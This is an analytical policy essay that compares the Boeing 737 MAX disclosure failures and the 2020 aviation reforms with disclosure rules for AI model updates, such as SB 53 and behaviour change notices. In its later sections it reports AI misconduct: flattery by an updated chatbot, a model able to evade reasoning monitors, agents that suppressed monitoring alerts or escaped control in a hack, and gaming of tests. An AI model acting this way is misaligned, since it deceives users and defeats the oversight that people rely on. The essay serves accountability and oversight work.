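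AI models rarely stay in service long enough to build a record like an airliner's. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and was redirecting requests for it to version 3.8 by 8 October, eight weeks later. Facchini tested four models in September 2025. Google and Mistral had retired theirs within nine months, and a hosting company had withdrawn DeepSeek's from its standard service. The National Academy of Engineering's *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation* (1994) put the time from project approval to certification of an aircraft at four to five years. Designers also studied the faults that earlier aircraft had shown in service.

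Popular chatbots build up a record of use much faster than aircraft. Hundreds of millions of people can expose an obvious fault within days, as they did with GPT-4o. But some harms develop slowly. If people become emotionally dependent on a chatbot over a year, its developer may have replaced the model several times before anyone can measure the effect.

Lessons from one model may still help with the next. In all 16 of Facchini's runs on the original pitch, which covered models from five developers, founders from elite universities received more money than others. An auditor who found this bias in 2025 would have been right to look for it in 2026, but might have checked the wrong measure. DeepSeek's older model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among funded founders, however, the gap in the amount received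 shrank from €30,435 to €9,403.

Slower releases would also leave faulty models in use for longer. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and less likely to reinforce delusions, though it still showed some sycophancy in almost every reply. Keeping GPT-4o for another five years to understand it better would not have been worthwhile. Frequent releases let developers fix faults quickly, but leave them without the long record needed to estimate how often a model fails in rare situations. This matters most where a rare failure could be catastrophic.

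### Earlier comparisons

According to the publisher of *Rational Accidents*, Downer concludes that people who properly understand airliner safety should doubt other technologies that experts call ultra-reliable. Most writers who compare aviation with AI are more hopeful, and several have drawn lessons from MCAS or from airline safety in general.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws an engineering lesson from MCAS, which is that a safety decision must never rest on one unvalidated source of data. This is good advice, but a second source helps only if it does not share the first one's weakness. GPT-4o's training and its trial with users shared a weakness, because both rewarded flattery.

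*Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) treats MCAS as a failure to align software with human intentions, and argues that people must be able to intervene without the system resisting them. That lesson applies well to AI. The paper's criticism that MCAS lacked "adaptive learning" is less convincing, because software that changed its own behaviour in flight would have been even harder to explain to pilots.

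Other writers recommend aviation's habits of reporting and teamwork. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) describes how people in aviation can report problems anonymously and without punishment, which lets analysts look for warning signs across the industry. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal to bring two aviation principles into European AI law: separating incident reports from legal liability, and creating independent investigators. It warns that earlier technologies offer only partial lessons. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) suggests that AI teams adopt crew resource management, the training that teaches flight crews to communicate and to question a superior. But speaking up may not be enough, as OpenAI's testers found with GPT-4o.

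The incident reporting proposals would be useful whether a seller wanted its product to seem old or new, but they require someone to recognise an incident. A pilot knows when an aircraft has nearly crashed, but a person who gets bad advice from a chatbot may not realise that it was bad, and so would not report it.

Two of the comparisons consider commercial incentives. *We're Not Done Yet*, by the US research organisation MITRE, lists the MAX as an example of a company leaving others to discover a system's limits. It notes that companies are under pressure to deploy products quickly and that Boeing initially blamed foreign pilots. But it does not mention that Boeing and AI developers have different incentives to disclose what is new.

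*The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (Hunt, 2020) examines whether competition makes companies careless as they adopt AI in aviation. According to its publisher, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Hunt found limited evidence of a race to the bottom on safety and some evidence of a "(long, slow) race to the top". In his summary of the report, Gupta (2020) stresses that the industry can develop standards on less critical tasks, such as planning routes, before it lets AI control a flight. Incentives to disclose are a related but separate question, since a careful company might still describe its product in whichever way is most profitable.

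### The lessons compared

| Lesson from aviation | Condition | Verdict for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers choose descriptions for their consequences | A label affects costs or sales | Holds, but sellers may lean towards either old or new |
| People relying on a system need to know how its behaviour changed | They can act on the information | Holds, though businesses and chatbot users need different information |
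| Small changes can interact | Parts of the product depend on one another | Holds more strongly, since one narrow change can affect unrelated behaviour |
| A regulator can have the fragments and miss the whole | Nobody connects the documents | Holds, but outsiders often lack the information that would connect them |
| Makers design products to avoid training | Customers face a training cost that the maker wants to avoid | Mostly fails for chatbots, and holds weakly where businesses must retest |
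| A maker can describe exactly what it changed | People wrote the rules | Holds for system prompts, but fails for learned behaviour |
| Slow change improves safety | Similar products stay in service and makers learn from failures | Weak at present, because developers replace models quickly and only some lessons carry over |
| Safety decisions need more than one source of evidence | The sources do not share the same weakness | Holds |
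| Reporting without punishment reveals hidden problems | People can recognise an incident | Holds for visible failures, less so for gradual harm or flattery |

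## Disclosure rules for makers who understate novelty

A maker that gains by seeming unchanged will rarely volunteer that its product is new, so someone else has to decide what counts as novel. Disclosure rules also have to define reportable changes by function rather than name, because Boeing's staff could call MCAS part of Speed Trim without changing its code. The engineers who approve a design, the officials who set pilot training and the pilots themselves need the same account of it. Otherwise a maker can tell the engineers about a system and leave it out of the manual.

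The US Congress wrote duties of this kind into the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. This was a change of direction. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains that Congress had previously encouraged the FAA to delegate its authority over new and revised designs to manufacturers' employees.

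### What a maker must disclose

Section 105 of the act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, directs the FAA to collect "safety critical information" about transport category airplanes, the class that includes airliners. The duty falls on companies that hold a type certificate or are applying for one. Amended certificates count, so a derivative like the MAX gets no exemption. The information has to include:

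- how a system works and how it can fail, if it operates critical flight controls or changes the aircraft's path or speed without a command from the crew;
- the same details for the autopilot and autothrottle, including how they show pilots which mode they are in;
- any failure or operating condition that the company expects to be hazardous or catastrophic, or has concluded would be;
- any handling fault that would break the rules if software did not correct it;
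- a safety assessment of the automatic systems above, and of anything else whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

MCAS moved the stabilizer without a pilot command, and Boeing added it because the MAX's handling would otherwise have fallen short of FAA standards. Under section 105, either fact would have required Boeing to report the system, whatever Boeing called it. FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), a proposed rule to implement section 105, gives MCAS as an example of software that corrects handling.

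Section 105 also requires the FAA to change its procedures for amended certificates. A maker would have to list all its new systems and planned changes to existing ones in a single document at the start. It would gain little by calling a function an addition to an old system, because additions go on the same list.

The FAA decides whether a system counts as "novel or unusual". It must set several milestones during certification and check at each one whether the system has changed enough to qualify. If it has, and the existing standards don't fit it, the FAA can write a special condition, which is an extra standard for that one feature.

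Pilots learn about an aircraft's systems from its manuals. The FAA must ensure that the manuals describe any system that acts on the controls without a pilot's command, and explain what the crew should do if it acts incorrectly.

### When, and to whom

The statute leaves the timing to the FAA, which proposed deadlines in January 2024. An applicant would have to submit its safety critical information within a year of applying or six months before it wants the certificate, whichever came earlier. If a later discovery or design change would materially alter the submission, the applicant would have three business days to tell the FAA.

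Companies that already hold certificates would have 90 days to hand over anything they knew but had not submitted. The FAA proposes to treat a fact as known to a company if a current manager or any employee involved in certification knows it, so a company could not plead ignorance merely because its executives had not heard about a fault.

New submissions would have to go to the FAA itself. Nearly every US company that holds one of these certificates runs an in-house unit that the FAA has authorised to act on its behalf, so a maker can sometimes submit a safety assessment to its own staff. Section 105 applies despite such delegation.

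These deadlines were still a proposal in March 2025. FAA officials had extended the comment period after companies and others asked for more time. FR Tracker's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), an entry in an automated index of federal rules, lists no matching final rule, though the index is incomplete.

In the meantime the FAA has relied on interim policy, beginning with *N 8110.118* (2023). It renewed the policy in March 2025 with *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants for Transport Category*, which asks applicants to label safety critical information in their certification plans. Applicants need not report speculative ideas, but should report a design change once they are more likely than not to adopt it. This trigger is sensible because it lets the FAA learn of a change before the maker has built everything else around it. But the policy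 is not binding, so the most precise part of the disclosure duty was still voluntary more than four years after the act.

### What silence costs

A company that knowingly breaks the disclosure duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. In setting the amount, the FAA must consider how long the company knew and said nothing.

A maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small compared with what a maker can gain. In the earlier example, a maker with an order for 200 aircraft saved an expected $20 million by calling its software an old function. To cancel that gain, the FAA would have to find 20 separate violations and impose the maximum penalty for each. Because the maker might not be caught, its expected penalty would be lower still. A stronger threat is the FAA's power to refuse or revoke the type certificate, which section 105 doesn't change.

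The act sets heavier penalties for aircraft that do not match their approved design. A maker that knowingly presents one for its first airworthiness certificate risks a penalty of up to $1 million per aircraft. The total grows with sales, as the gain from silence usually does, and could reach $200 million for an order of 200 aircraft. The penalty might have applied to the MAX, which Boeing continued to deliver even though it knew from August 2017 that the sensor-disagreement alert was faulty.

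The FAA must also revoke the airline transport pilot certificate of anyone who, acting for a maker, knowingly makes a false statement about safety critical information. An earlier bill seems to have gone further. *Legislated Disclosures NOT the answer to better TC applications*, a post by the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions, summarises it as revoking the certificate of a person who fails to disclose. The enacted version punishes knowingly false statements, and makers can usually downplay novelty without making one. It would probably not apply to the employees who described MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, because that description was technically accurate.

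### What changed on the MAX

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, a month before the act became law, so the repairs did not depend on the new disclosure duties. After inviting public comment, the agency ordered changes to the flight-control software and the crew's procedures. MCAS now compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and acts only once each time the angle rises too high. Pilots can overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

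Boeing put MCAS back in the pilots' manuals. Pilots also had to train in a simulator before they flew the MAX again, an expense Boeing had promised airlines they would avoid.

Congress later required further safety enhancements specifically for the MAX, in another section of *Title 49* of the U.S. Code. Newly built aircraft must have them one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, the largest version, and nobody may fly a MAX without them three years after that certification.

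### The MAX under the new duties

If section 105 and the FAA's proposed deadlines had been in force when Boeing applied to amend the 737's certificate in 2012, its opening document would have listed every new or altered system then planned. If MCAS was still too vague to include, Boeing would have had another year to submit the details. That deadline would have fallen in 2013, the year employees settled on the Speed Trim description.

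Boeing could still have used the familiar name for MCAS, and the name might still have reassured a hurried reader. But Boeing could no longer have used it to keep MCAS out of the report, where the FAA would have read that the software moved the stabilizer by itself, why the aircraft needed it and how it could fail.

The 2012 simulator session is a harder case. Boeing would have had to report any failure that it "has concluded" would be catastrophic. One of its test pilots had used that word, but the company could have argued that a pilot's remark was not its conclusion. It would still have had to disclose that MCAS could activate without cause, because that was one of the system's failure modes, but perhaps not how slowly the test pilot had responded.

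By 2016 Boeing had redesigned MCAS. The system could now move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, rather than 0.55, and operate at fairly low altitudes and speeds. Investigators found that Boeing did not adequately disclose these changes to the FAA. Under the interim policy, Boeing should have reported them once it was likely to adopt them. Under the proposed rule, it would have had three business days. Either way, the FAA would have known within days of Boeing approving the redesign, about a year before the agency certified the aircraft.

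The act also orders the FAA to write rules requiring makers to update their safety assessments after each significant change. Both the engineers who certify the design and the officials responsible for flight standards must review the update. In 2016 these two groups had different information. The House committee's staff found that the official who agreed to remove MCAS from the manual did not know about the redesign.

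The FAA could not grant that request today because the statute itself requires the agency to keep such a system in the manual. That duty applies however the maker describes the system and whether or not the rule on deadlines is final. It is the new duty that would most clearly have changed what the pilots on both flights knew.

Congress also tried to restrict promises to customers. Until the FAA has set the training requirements for an aircraft, an applicant may not offer a buyer rebates or other financial incentives tied to training, and may make promises about training only with a clear disclaimer. Boeing's 2014 press release about simulator training would have needed such a disclaimer. The ban on incentives might not have covered the Southwest contract, because Boeing signed it in 2011 and the ban applies only to a company that has applied for a certificate. A maker could therefore avoid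 the ban by selling aircraft before applying.

### Where the maker's judgement still counts

The FAA expects its proposed rule to cost very little because makers already submit most of the information under existing requirements. It says another submission would still be useful because makers would have to identify the information as safety critical, where they now leave it scattered through other documents. This would help the FAA to see how separate facts about a system fit together, provided that makers do not bury the most important ones by labelling too much as safety critical. The proposal slightly increases that risk by requiring "all" details of certain systems where the statute requires "any", although it limits these to details relevant to a system's function, failure or suitability for use.

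Section 108 of the act requires the FAA to assemble a team to help review each application, including specialists in software, human factors and pilot training. The team looks for new technology and for features that could be catastrophic alone or in combination with another failure. The FAA must answer each of the team's recommendations in writing and keep the answers on file, which would make warnings harder to ignore or lose.

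Makers also still write the first description. They propose the certification plan, and several of the duties depend on how severely they rate a failure. The FAA allows more serious failures to occur less often, on a scale that many makers already use. Suppose that a fleet of 400 aircraft flies 3,000 hours each per year, or 1.2 million hours in total:

| Severity of the failure | Highest rate allowed per flight hour | What that means for this fleet |
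|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 12 a year |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | One every 8 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | One every 830 years |

A maker that rates a catastrophic failure as major can design for a failure rate 10,000 times too high. It may also believe that it has nothing hazardous to report. Investigators concluded that Boeing should have treated the failure of MCAS as catastrophic because the system relied on a single sensor. Disclosure duties that depend only on what a system does are much less vulnerable to this kind of mistake, because nobody has to estimate a probability to see that a system moves the stabilizer without a pilot's command.

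Disclosing a wrong assessment does not correct it. Boeing's analysis considered what would happen if MCAS activated once, but not repeatedly. If Boeing had sent that analysis to the FAA promptly and in full, the agency would have received it sooner, but with the same error.

Congress separately ordered rules on safety assessments that would require makers to hand over their data and assumptions along with their conclusions, and to consider effects on the whole aircraft and realistic reaction times for pilots. A related ban will stop the FAA from certifying a new airliner whose maker has not justified its assumptions about reaction times, but the ban starts only once the FAA has issued regulations on the subject. In August 2024 the FAA did finish a rule that standardises how makers assess the safety of aircraft systems. That year Congress also added to the U.S. Code a requirement that applicants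 certify that their design data comply with the standards. This gives makers a reason to check their work, but a maker that has overlooked a danger can still sign in good faith.

There is much less evidence that the reforms work than that they were needed. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported on the MAX in June 2020 and again in February 2021, when it found that weaknesses in certification and delegation had hindered the FAA's oversight. Both reports examine the old system, and the later one appeared only two months after the act. A proper test would compare how soon makers told the FAA about major design changes before and after 2020, but it would have few cases because airliners take years to certify.

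### Would a new type certificate have helped?

Some critics wanted a simpler remedy, barring makers from amending a certificate from the 1960s. In January 2020 a special committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded that certifying the MAX as a new type would not have made it safer. The House committee's staff disagreed, citing two crashes in under five months by an aircraft the FAA considered compliant as evidence that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed.

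The special committee was probably right about MCAS, because a new certificate would not have corrected Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, and Boeing's engineers would have written much the same safety assessment. Its conclusion is less convincing for the aircraft as a whole, because the FAA had allowed the MAX to keep an older cockpit warning system that a new type could not have used. On both flights that crashed, the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes while a stall warning continued. A modern system that ranked the warnings might have helped the crews, though nobody can know whether it would have saved them.

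Congress left the argument unresolved and, in Section 117 of the act, told the FAA to revise the process for amended certificates and decide how far certain features should rule out using one. Those features include a new or revised flight-control system, and a physical change to the aircraft that requires new software to keep its handling acceptable. The larger engines and MCAS closely fit the second description. The FAA must also define a "substantial" change by objective criteria and consider whether a certificate should eventually become too old to amend.

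Requiring a new certificate for more changes would give makers more reason to present a change as minor. A maker might also leave out a useful safety improvement to avoid the expense of a new certificate. Requiring makers to report a system and describe it to pilots, whichever certificate the aircraft has, gives them much less reason to do either.

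## Disclosure rules for developers who advertise novelty

The 2020 aviation act requires manufacturers to report systems that they might prefer to call old. An AI developer that has just briefed the press on its new model has already publicized it, so a duty to announce the model would mostly repeat the developer's advertising.

Part of California's SB 53 has this weakness. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the developer of a frontier model to publish, at launch, its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. OpenAI could probably have taken most of this from its marketing for Astra. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more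 than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

Someone who has read the launch post mainly needs to know what became worse, what behaves differently and what the developer did not test. OpenAI's release note for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o included almost none of this.

### Behaviour change notices

A behaviour change notice is a dated public entry that describes how one version of a model behaves differently from the last and lists the faults the developer knows about. Writing the notice is also useful in itself, because someone at the company has to decide which changes to list as worse.

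In its post-mortem, OpenAI first promises to tell users about every update to the models in ChatGPT. Further down, it says only that it will "try" to communicate subtle changes that can meaningfully affect how people use ChatGPT.

OpenAI has not fully kept the firmer promise. It was late to disclose GPT-5.2's shorter thinking time, and the entry for the o4-mini release is missing. The GPT-5.2 delay is hard to reconcile even with the softer promise, because the settings involved exist to control how long the model thinks.

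It has done better with small changes in manner, though it does not always mention limitations. Outsiders can judge only the changes they know about, so the full record may be worse.

A notice can include only what the developer knows, and the developer chooses the wording, so "improved personality" might pass as a description. A rule could partly address these weaknesses by requiring every notice to use the same headings, including one for behaviour the developer did not test.

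### A notice for the GPT-4o update

The draft below imagines what OpenAI could have published on 25 April 2025. It relies on facts that the company disclosed a week later.

| Draft notice | Could OpenAI have written it before launch? |
|---|---|
| This update replaces the current GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The name stays the same. | Yes |
| We have changed the model's use of memory and given it fresher data. Training now also takes account of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. | Yes |
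| People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new training signal could make the model too agreeable. | Yes, as a risk |
| Our tests looked good and a small group of users liked the model. Some of our expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. | Yes |
| We have not tested whether it flatters people more than the last version did. | Yes |
| In a fixed set of conversations, it endorsed a mistaken or harmful view in __% of cases, against __% for the last version. | No, this needed a sycophancy test |
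| For some users, memory makes the flattery worse. | No, this also needed a test |
| If we find a serious fault, we will restore the last version. | Yes |

OpenAI could have written six of the eight entries without further testing. Users would not have learned from those entries that the model had become sycophantic, but they would have had a reason to watch for it. Whoever approved the notice would also have seen the testers' doubts directly above the admission that nobody had measured flattery. Seeing the two together might have led them to delay the launch, though OpenAI already knew both facts and went ahead.

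### Testing both versions in the same way

To complete the disclosure, a developer needs to test the old and new versions on the same questions, with the same settings and scoring. It should choose all three before it sees any results, and publish the results whatever they are. OpenAI's launch table for Astra would have failed this standard because its results came from two different harnesses.

Suppose the old version endorses a mistaken view in 80 of 1,000 conversations and the new version does so in 140. The rate has risen from 8% to 14%. Treating the two sets of answers as independent, the standard error of the difference is:

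√(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 1,000 + 0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.014

The 95% range extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side, so the true increase is probably between 3.3 and 8.7 percentage points. With only 100 conversations and the same rates, the range would run from a fall of 2.6 points to a rise of 14.6. A developer could then truthfully report "no significant change" about a model that had become much more flattering. Developers should therefore publish the sample size and margin of error with the result.

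McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a checklist for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, AI companies and elsewhere. A developer following it would state the exact model version it tested, which safeguards were switched on, and what result would prove its conclusion wrong. It would also say whether it had registered that condition in advance.

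Two of the checklist's other items would have been useful for GPT-4o. They cover how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether there was any notable disagreement among them about the results. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts that its measurements did not support, and the second item would have made that disagreement public.

STREAM is voluntary, and McCaslin and colleagues stress that it covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests, so a developer could report a useless test perfectly. The checklist also lets developers choose what to compare against, so a rule about updates would have to specify the previous version as the comparison.

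Current reporting falls far short of this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that gathers published test results into a common format, covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, outsiders had reported 16.6% of these settings and developers 0.0%.

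Of the model and benchmark pairs, 98.2% had a result reported by only one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some gaps probably come from different set-ups, as with Astra, and not from dishonesty, but the missing settings make it hard to tell.

Evaluation Cards can show that a test is badly documented, but not that a developer ran a test and didn't report it. To detect unreported tests, a disclosure rule would have to require developers to register tests before running them. It would also have to make a small core of tests compulsory, because developers who must publish every result have a reason to run fewer tests.

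### Agreeing the changes in advance

The FDA already has a procedure for medical software that keeps learning. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the maker of a device to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. The maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again, but other significant changes still need a new application.

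For example, the maker of software that finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from more hospitals, provided it still finds a stated share of fractures. Under the FDA's guidance, makers should also explain how they will inform users about updates.

A plan for a chatbot could set a limit on flattery. If the current version endorses mistaken views in 8% of test conversations, the developer might be free to adjust the model's manner as long as the rate stays at or below 9%. The update in the earlier example, at 14%, would need a full report before release. The limit should stay tied to the original version, because if each update could be one point worse than the last, ten updates could raise the rate from 8% to 18%, much as 510(k) devices can drift from their original predicates.

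This arrangement makes small changes easy to declare, so developers have much less reason to hide them. It also includes tests of the combined product. The GPT-4o update would have passed if its changes had been checked only one at a time.

The idea works less well for a chatbot, which does thousands of tasks, than for an X-ray program that does one. No plan could set limits for every kind of behaviour, and a developer might choose limits it expected to meet. The FDA can reject a poor plan for a medical device, but no agency approves plans for updates to general chatbots.

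### Notice, old versions and rollback

Developers can also give customers advance notice and access to both the old and new versions, so that a business can run its own tests before it switches, including tests the developer would never have thought of. Dated versions already make this possible for as long as the developer keeps selling them.

ChatGPT users got no advance notice of the GPT-4o update. OpenAI has since promised to let volunteers try some versions before launch. These trials may reveal faults that annoy people, but volunteers could easily enjoy a flattering model, as the users in OpenAI's first trial apparently did.

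Rollback means restoring the old version when the new one fails. It helps even when nobody knew about the fault beforehand, as with GPT-4o. But it starts only after someone notices the problem, so it does little about harms that develop slowly, such as emotional dependence. It also may not work for open-weight models, which anyone can download. McCaslin and colleagues point out that decisions to release these models are often irreversible.

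Developers should have to keep an old version available for a minimum period after releasing a new one, but they should be able to withdraw a dangerous version at once if they explain why. A right to keep the old version indefinitely would be a mistake, because it would also keep that version's faults in use.

### Outside verification

None of these remedies shows whether the developer is telling the truth. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but it does not require outside testing, so a developer could comply by writing that no evaluators were involved.

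*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. The law leaves AI companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they have much of the relevant expertise, and it gives government bodies a role in checking their claims. The report presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It identifies early choices that will shape the results, such as how detailed the companies' frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident reports.

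The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation is less hopeful about how compliance will be checked. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", and that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's Attorney General. The group does credit the law with protecting whistleblowers.

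California has since begun to regulate the auditors through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors will have to register with the state, and they may not review their own earlier work or take a job where a financial interest would impair their objectivity. The laws do not require any AI developer to hire an auditor. They also cover only audits needed for compliance with state law, so an auditor checking a developer's SB 53 report would have no duty to look for flattery.

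American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois's law with those of California and New York because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois is due to go further by requiring audits from 2028. A bill before the US Congress would also require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

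Evaluators who work inside a company could see more than an auditor who visits once a year. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting embedded outside evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. They might learn of an unfavourable test result before anyone decided whether to publish it. The value of the pledges depends on whether the evaluators can publish without the company's permission and whether the company can remove them.

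Auditors also need companies to invite them back. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In November, a panel advising Newsom recommended that California license auditors, consider assigning them to companies itself, and make independent testing compulsory. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law.

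### SB 53 and the missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, the watchdog that had challenged the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, showed in September 2026 how much an outsider can check from public documents alone. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's allegation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, sorts risks into tiers from one to three. The company then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

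This matters legally because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework. The developer must also summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments it makes under that framework, and their results, whenever it deploys a new frontier model.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" of its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and it said the new document explains how those practices match specific legal requirements. That answer is reasonable for hacking, where readers already knew that OpenAI had put Astra in its highest category, but weaker for loss of control, the risk that people cannot reliably direct or shut down a model. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk.

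The wording of the new framework partly supports each side. OpenAI commits to estimating risks by tier only "where appropriate and practicable", and it does not expressly promise to publish the tiers. It has set none for harmful manipulation and calls most of those for loss of control exploratory. But it says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss of control, that it reviews the tiers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches.

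So if OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under this framework, SB 53 required it to summarise the result. If it did not, it seems not to have followed its framework. OpenAI might reply that Astra's system card covers the subject without using the word "tier", and the law allows a developer to put the required summary in a system card. The allegation is plausible on this one risk, but unproven.

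The second tier for loss of control describes a model that can reliably evade detection across various tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI disclosed in the system card that Astra could evade this monitoring when told to, and said it had seen no evidence that the model hid its reasoning inside ordinary text. Because OpenAI did not state a tier, readers cannot tell whether it considers the evasion reliable enough for the second tier.

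The penalty is modest. It is up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). In the earlier invented example, the developer expected $200 million in extra sales from a launch. Three violations would cost it at most $3 million, or 1.5% of those sales. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the law classes as large, the maximum penalty for one violation would be 0.2% of a year's revenue.

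There appears to have been no public finding on the allegation. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, but over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which its agents escaped control. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he is suing under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, and seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, so 400 violations would cost a defendant $1 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

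Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state judged the Hugging Face attack to fall below SB 53's threshold for reporting. Most of the incidents that developers must report under the law involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Private groups cannot sue under SB 53's disclosure rules, so four of them sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

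A deeper problem with enforcing promises that companies write for themselves is that a vague promise is safer than a precise one, so a company that loses an argument over a clear commitment may write a looser one next year. When the Midas Project criticised the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February, OpenAI replied that extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high hacking ability with the ability to work alone for long periods. Fortune reported that the company also admitted the wording of its Preparedness Framework was "ambiguous".

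Vagueness also affects updates. SB 53 requires large developers to explain when they consider a model "substantially modified", but OpenAI's framework never uses the phrase. The closest passage concerns European law and gives examples of when OpenAI would update a report, such as after a material change in capabilities or a serious incident. An update that made a model more flattering but no more capable might not qualify. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Newsom's panel wants the state to set baseline standards itself. Compulsory headings for behaviour changes would be a good addition to those standards.

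### Objections

Candid developers attract bad press, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, and they may also attract lawsuits. Bonta's complaint cites more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI itself had reported to his office. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it also uses OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. A cautious lawyer could conclude that OpenAI should have said less, but silence was not safe either, because Bonta also complains that OpenAI's lack of transparency has left the full extent of the problem unknown.

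Common tests would make candour less damaging to a company, because a journalist who had its bad result could look up everyone else's. The company with the worst result would still suffer, as it should. Legislators could also bar the use of prompt, honest reports to increase a penalty, while leaving companies liable for the harm itself. One of California's auditor laws already lets an audit count in a company's favour when the company faces liability for harm.

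Developers can game any test they know in advance. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. An AI developer could train a model to disagree politely on the exact questions in a sycophancy test while it still flatters people everywhere else. An outside body could keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, while keeping enough old ones to compare versions of the model. This would make gaming harder but not impossible, since a model may recognise that it is being tested.

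Some details would help attackers, particularly the weaknesses of a safeguard or the questions in a weapons test. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving these details to an independent body and printing its statement in the public report. SB 53 permits redactions, but the developer must generally describe and justify them, and keep the full text for five years. It also allows redactions for trade secrets, an exception that a company could interpret too broadly. These concerns do little to justify leaving out a rise in a model's flattery, because knowing about it would hardly help an attacker.

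Most users will ignore a long notice. They may read one sentence in the chat window, such as "This version agrees with you more often than the last one, including when you are wrong", if developers use that space only for changes that affect safety. The full notice can serve businesses, researchers and reporters, who pass on what matters. For example, the Midas Project compared a governance framework with three system cards, which few ChatGPT users will do, and anyone who read the news could learn what was missing.

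The table matches the remedies to four kinds of change, including changes that a developer overstates. The entries are judgements and assume that the developer has to take part.

| Remedy | Concealed | Downplayed | Unknown to the developer | Overstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour change notice | Weak unless someone checks it | Good if the headings are compulsory | Weak, but can reveal which tests are missing | Some help if it must list what became worse |
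| Fixed before-and-after tests | Good for behaviour the tests cover | Good, because readers can see the size of the change | Good for behaviour the tests cover | Good, because both versions use the same set-up |
| Advance notice, old versions and rollback | Some help, as customers can compare versions | Some help, for the same reason | Good at limiting harm once someone finds the fault | Some help, as customers can try the model on their own work |
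| Predetermined change control plan | Good if an outsider enforces it | Good, because the limits are numerical | Only if the plan includes the right test | Little help |
| Outside verification | Best, if the verifier can see internal results | Good | Some help from new tests and fresh testers | Good if the verifier repeats the test |
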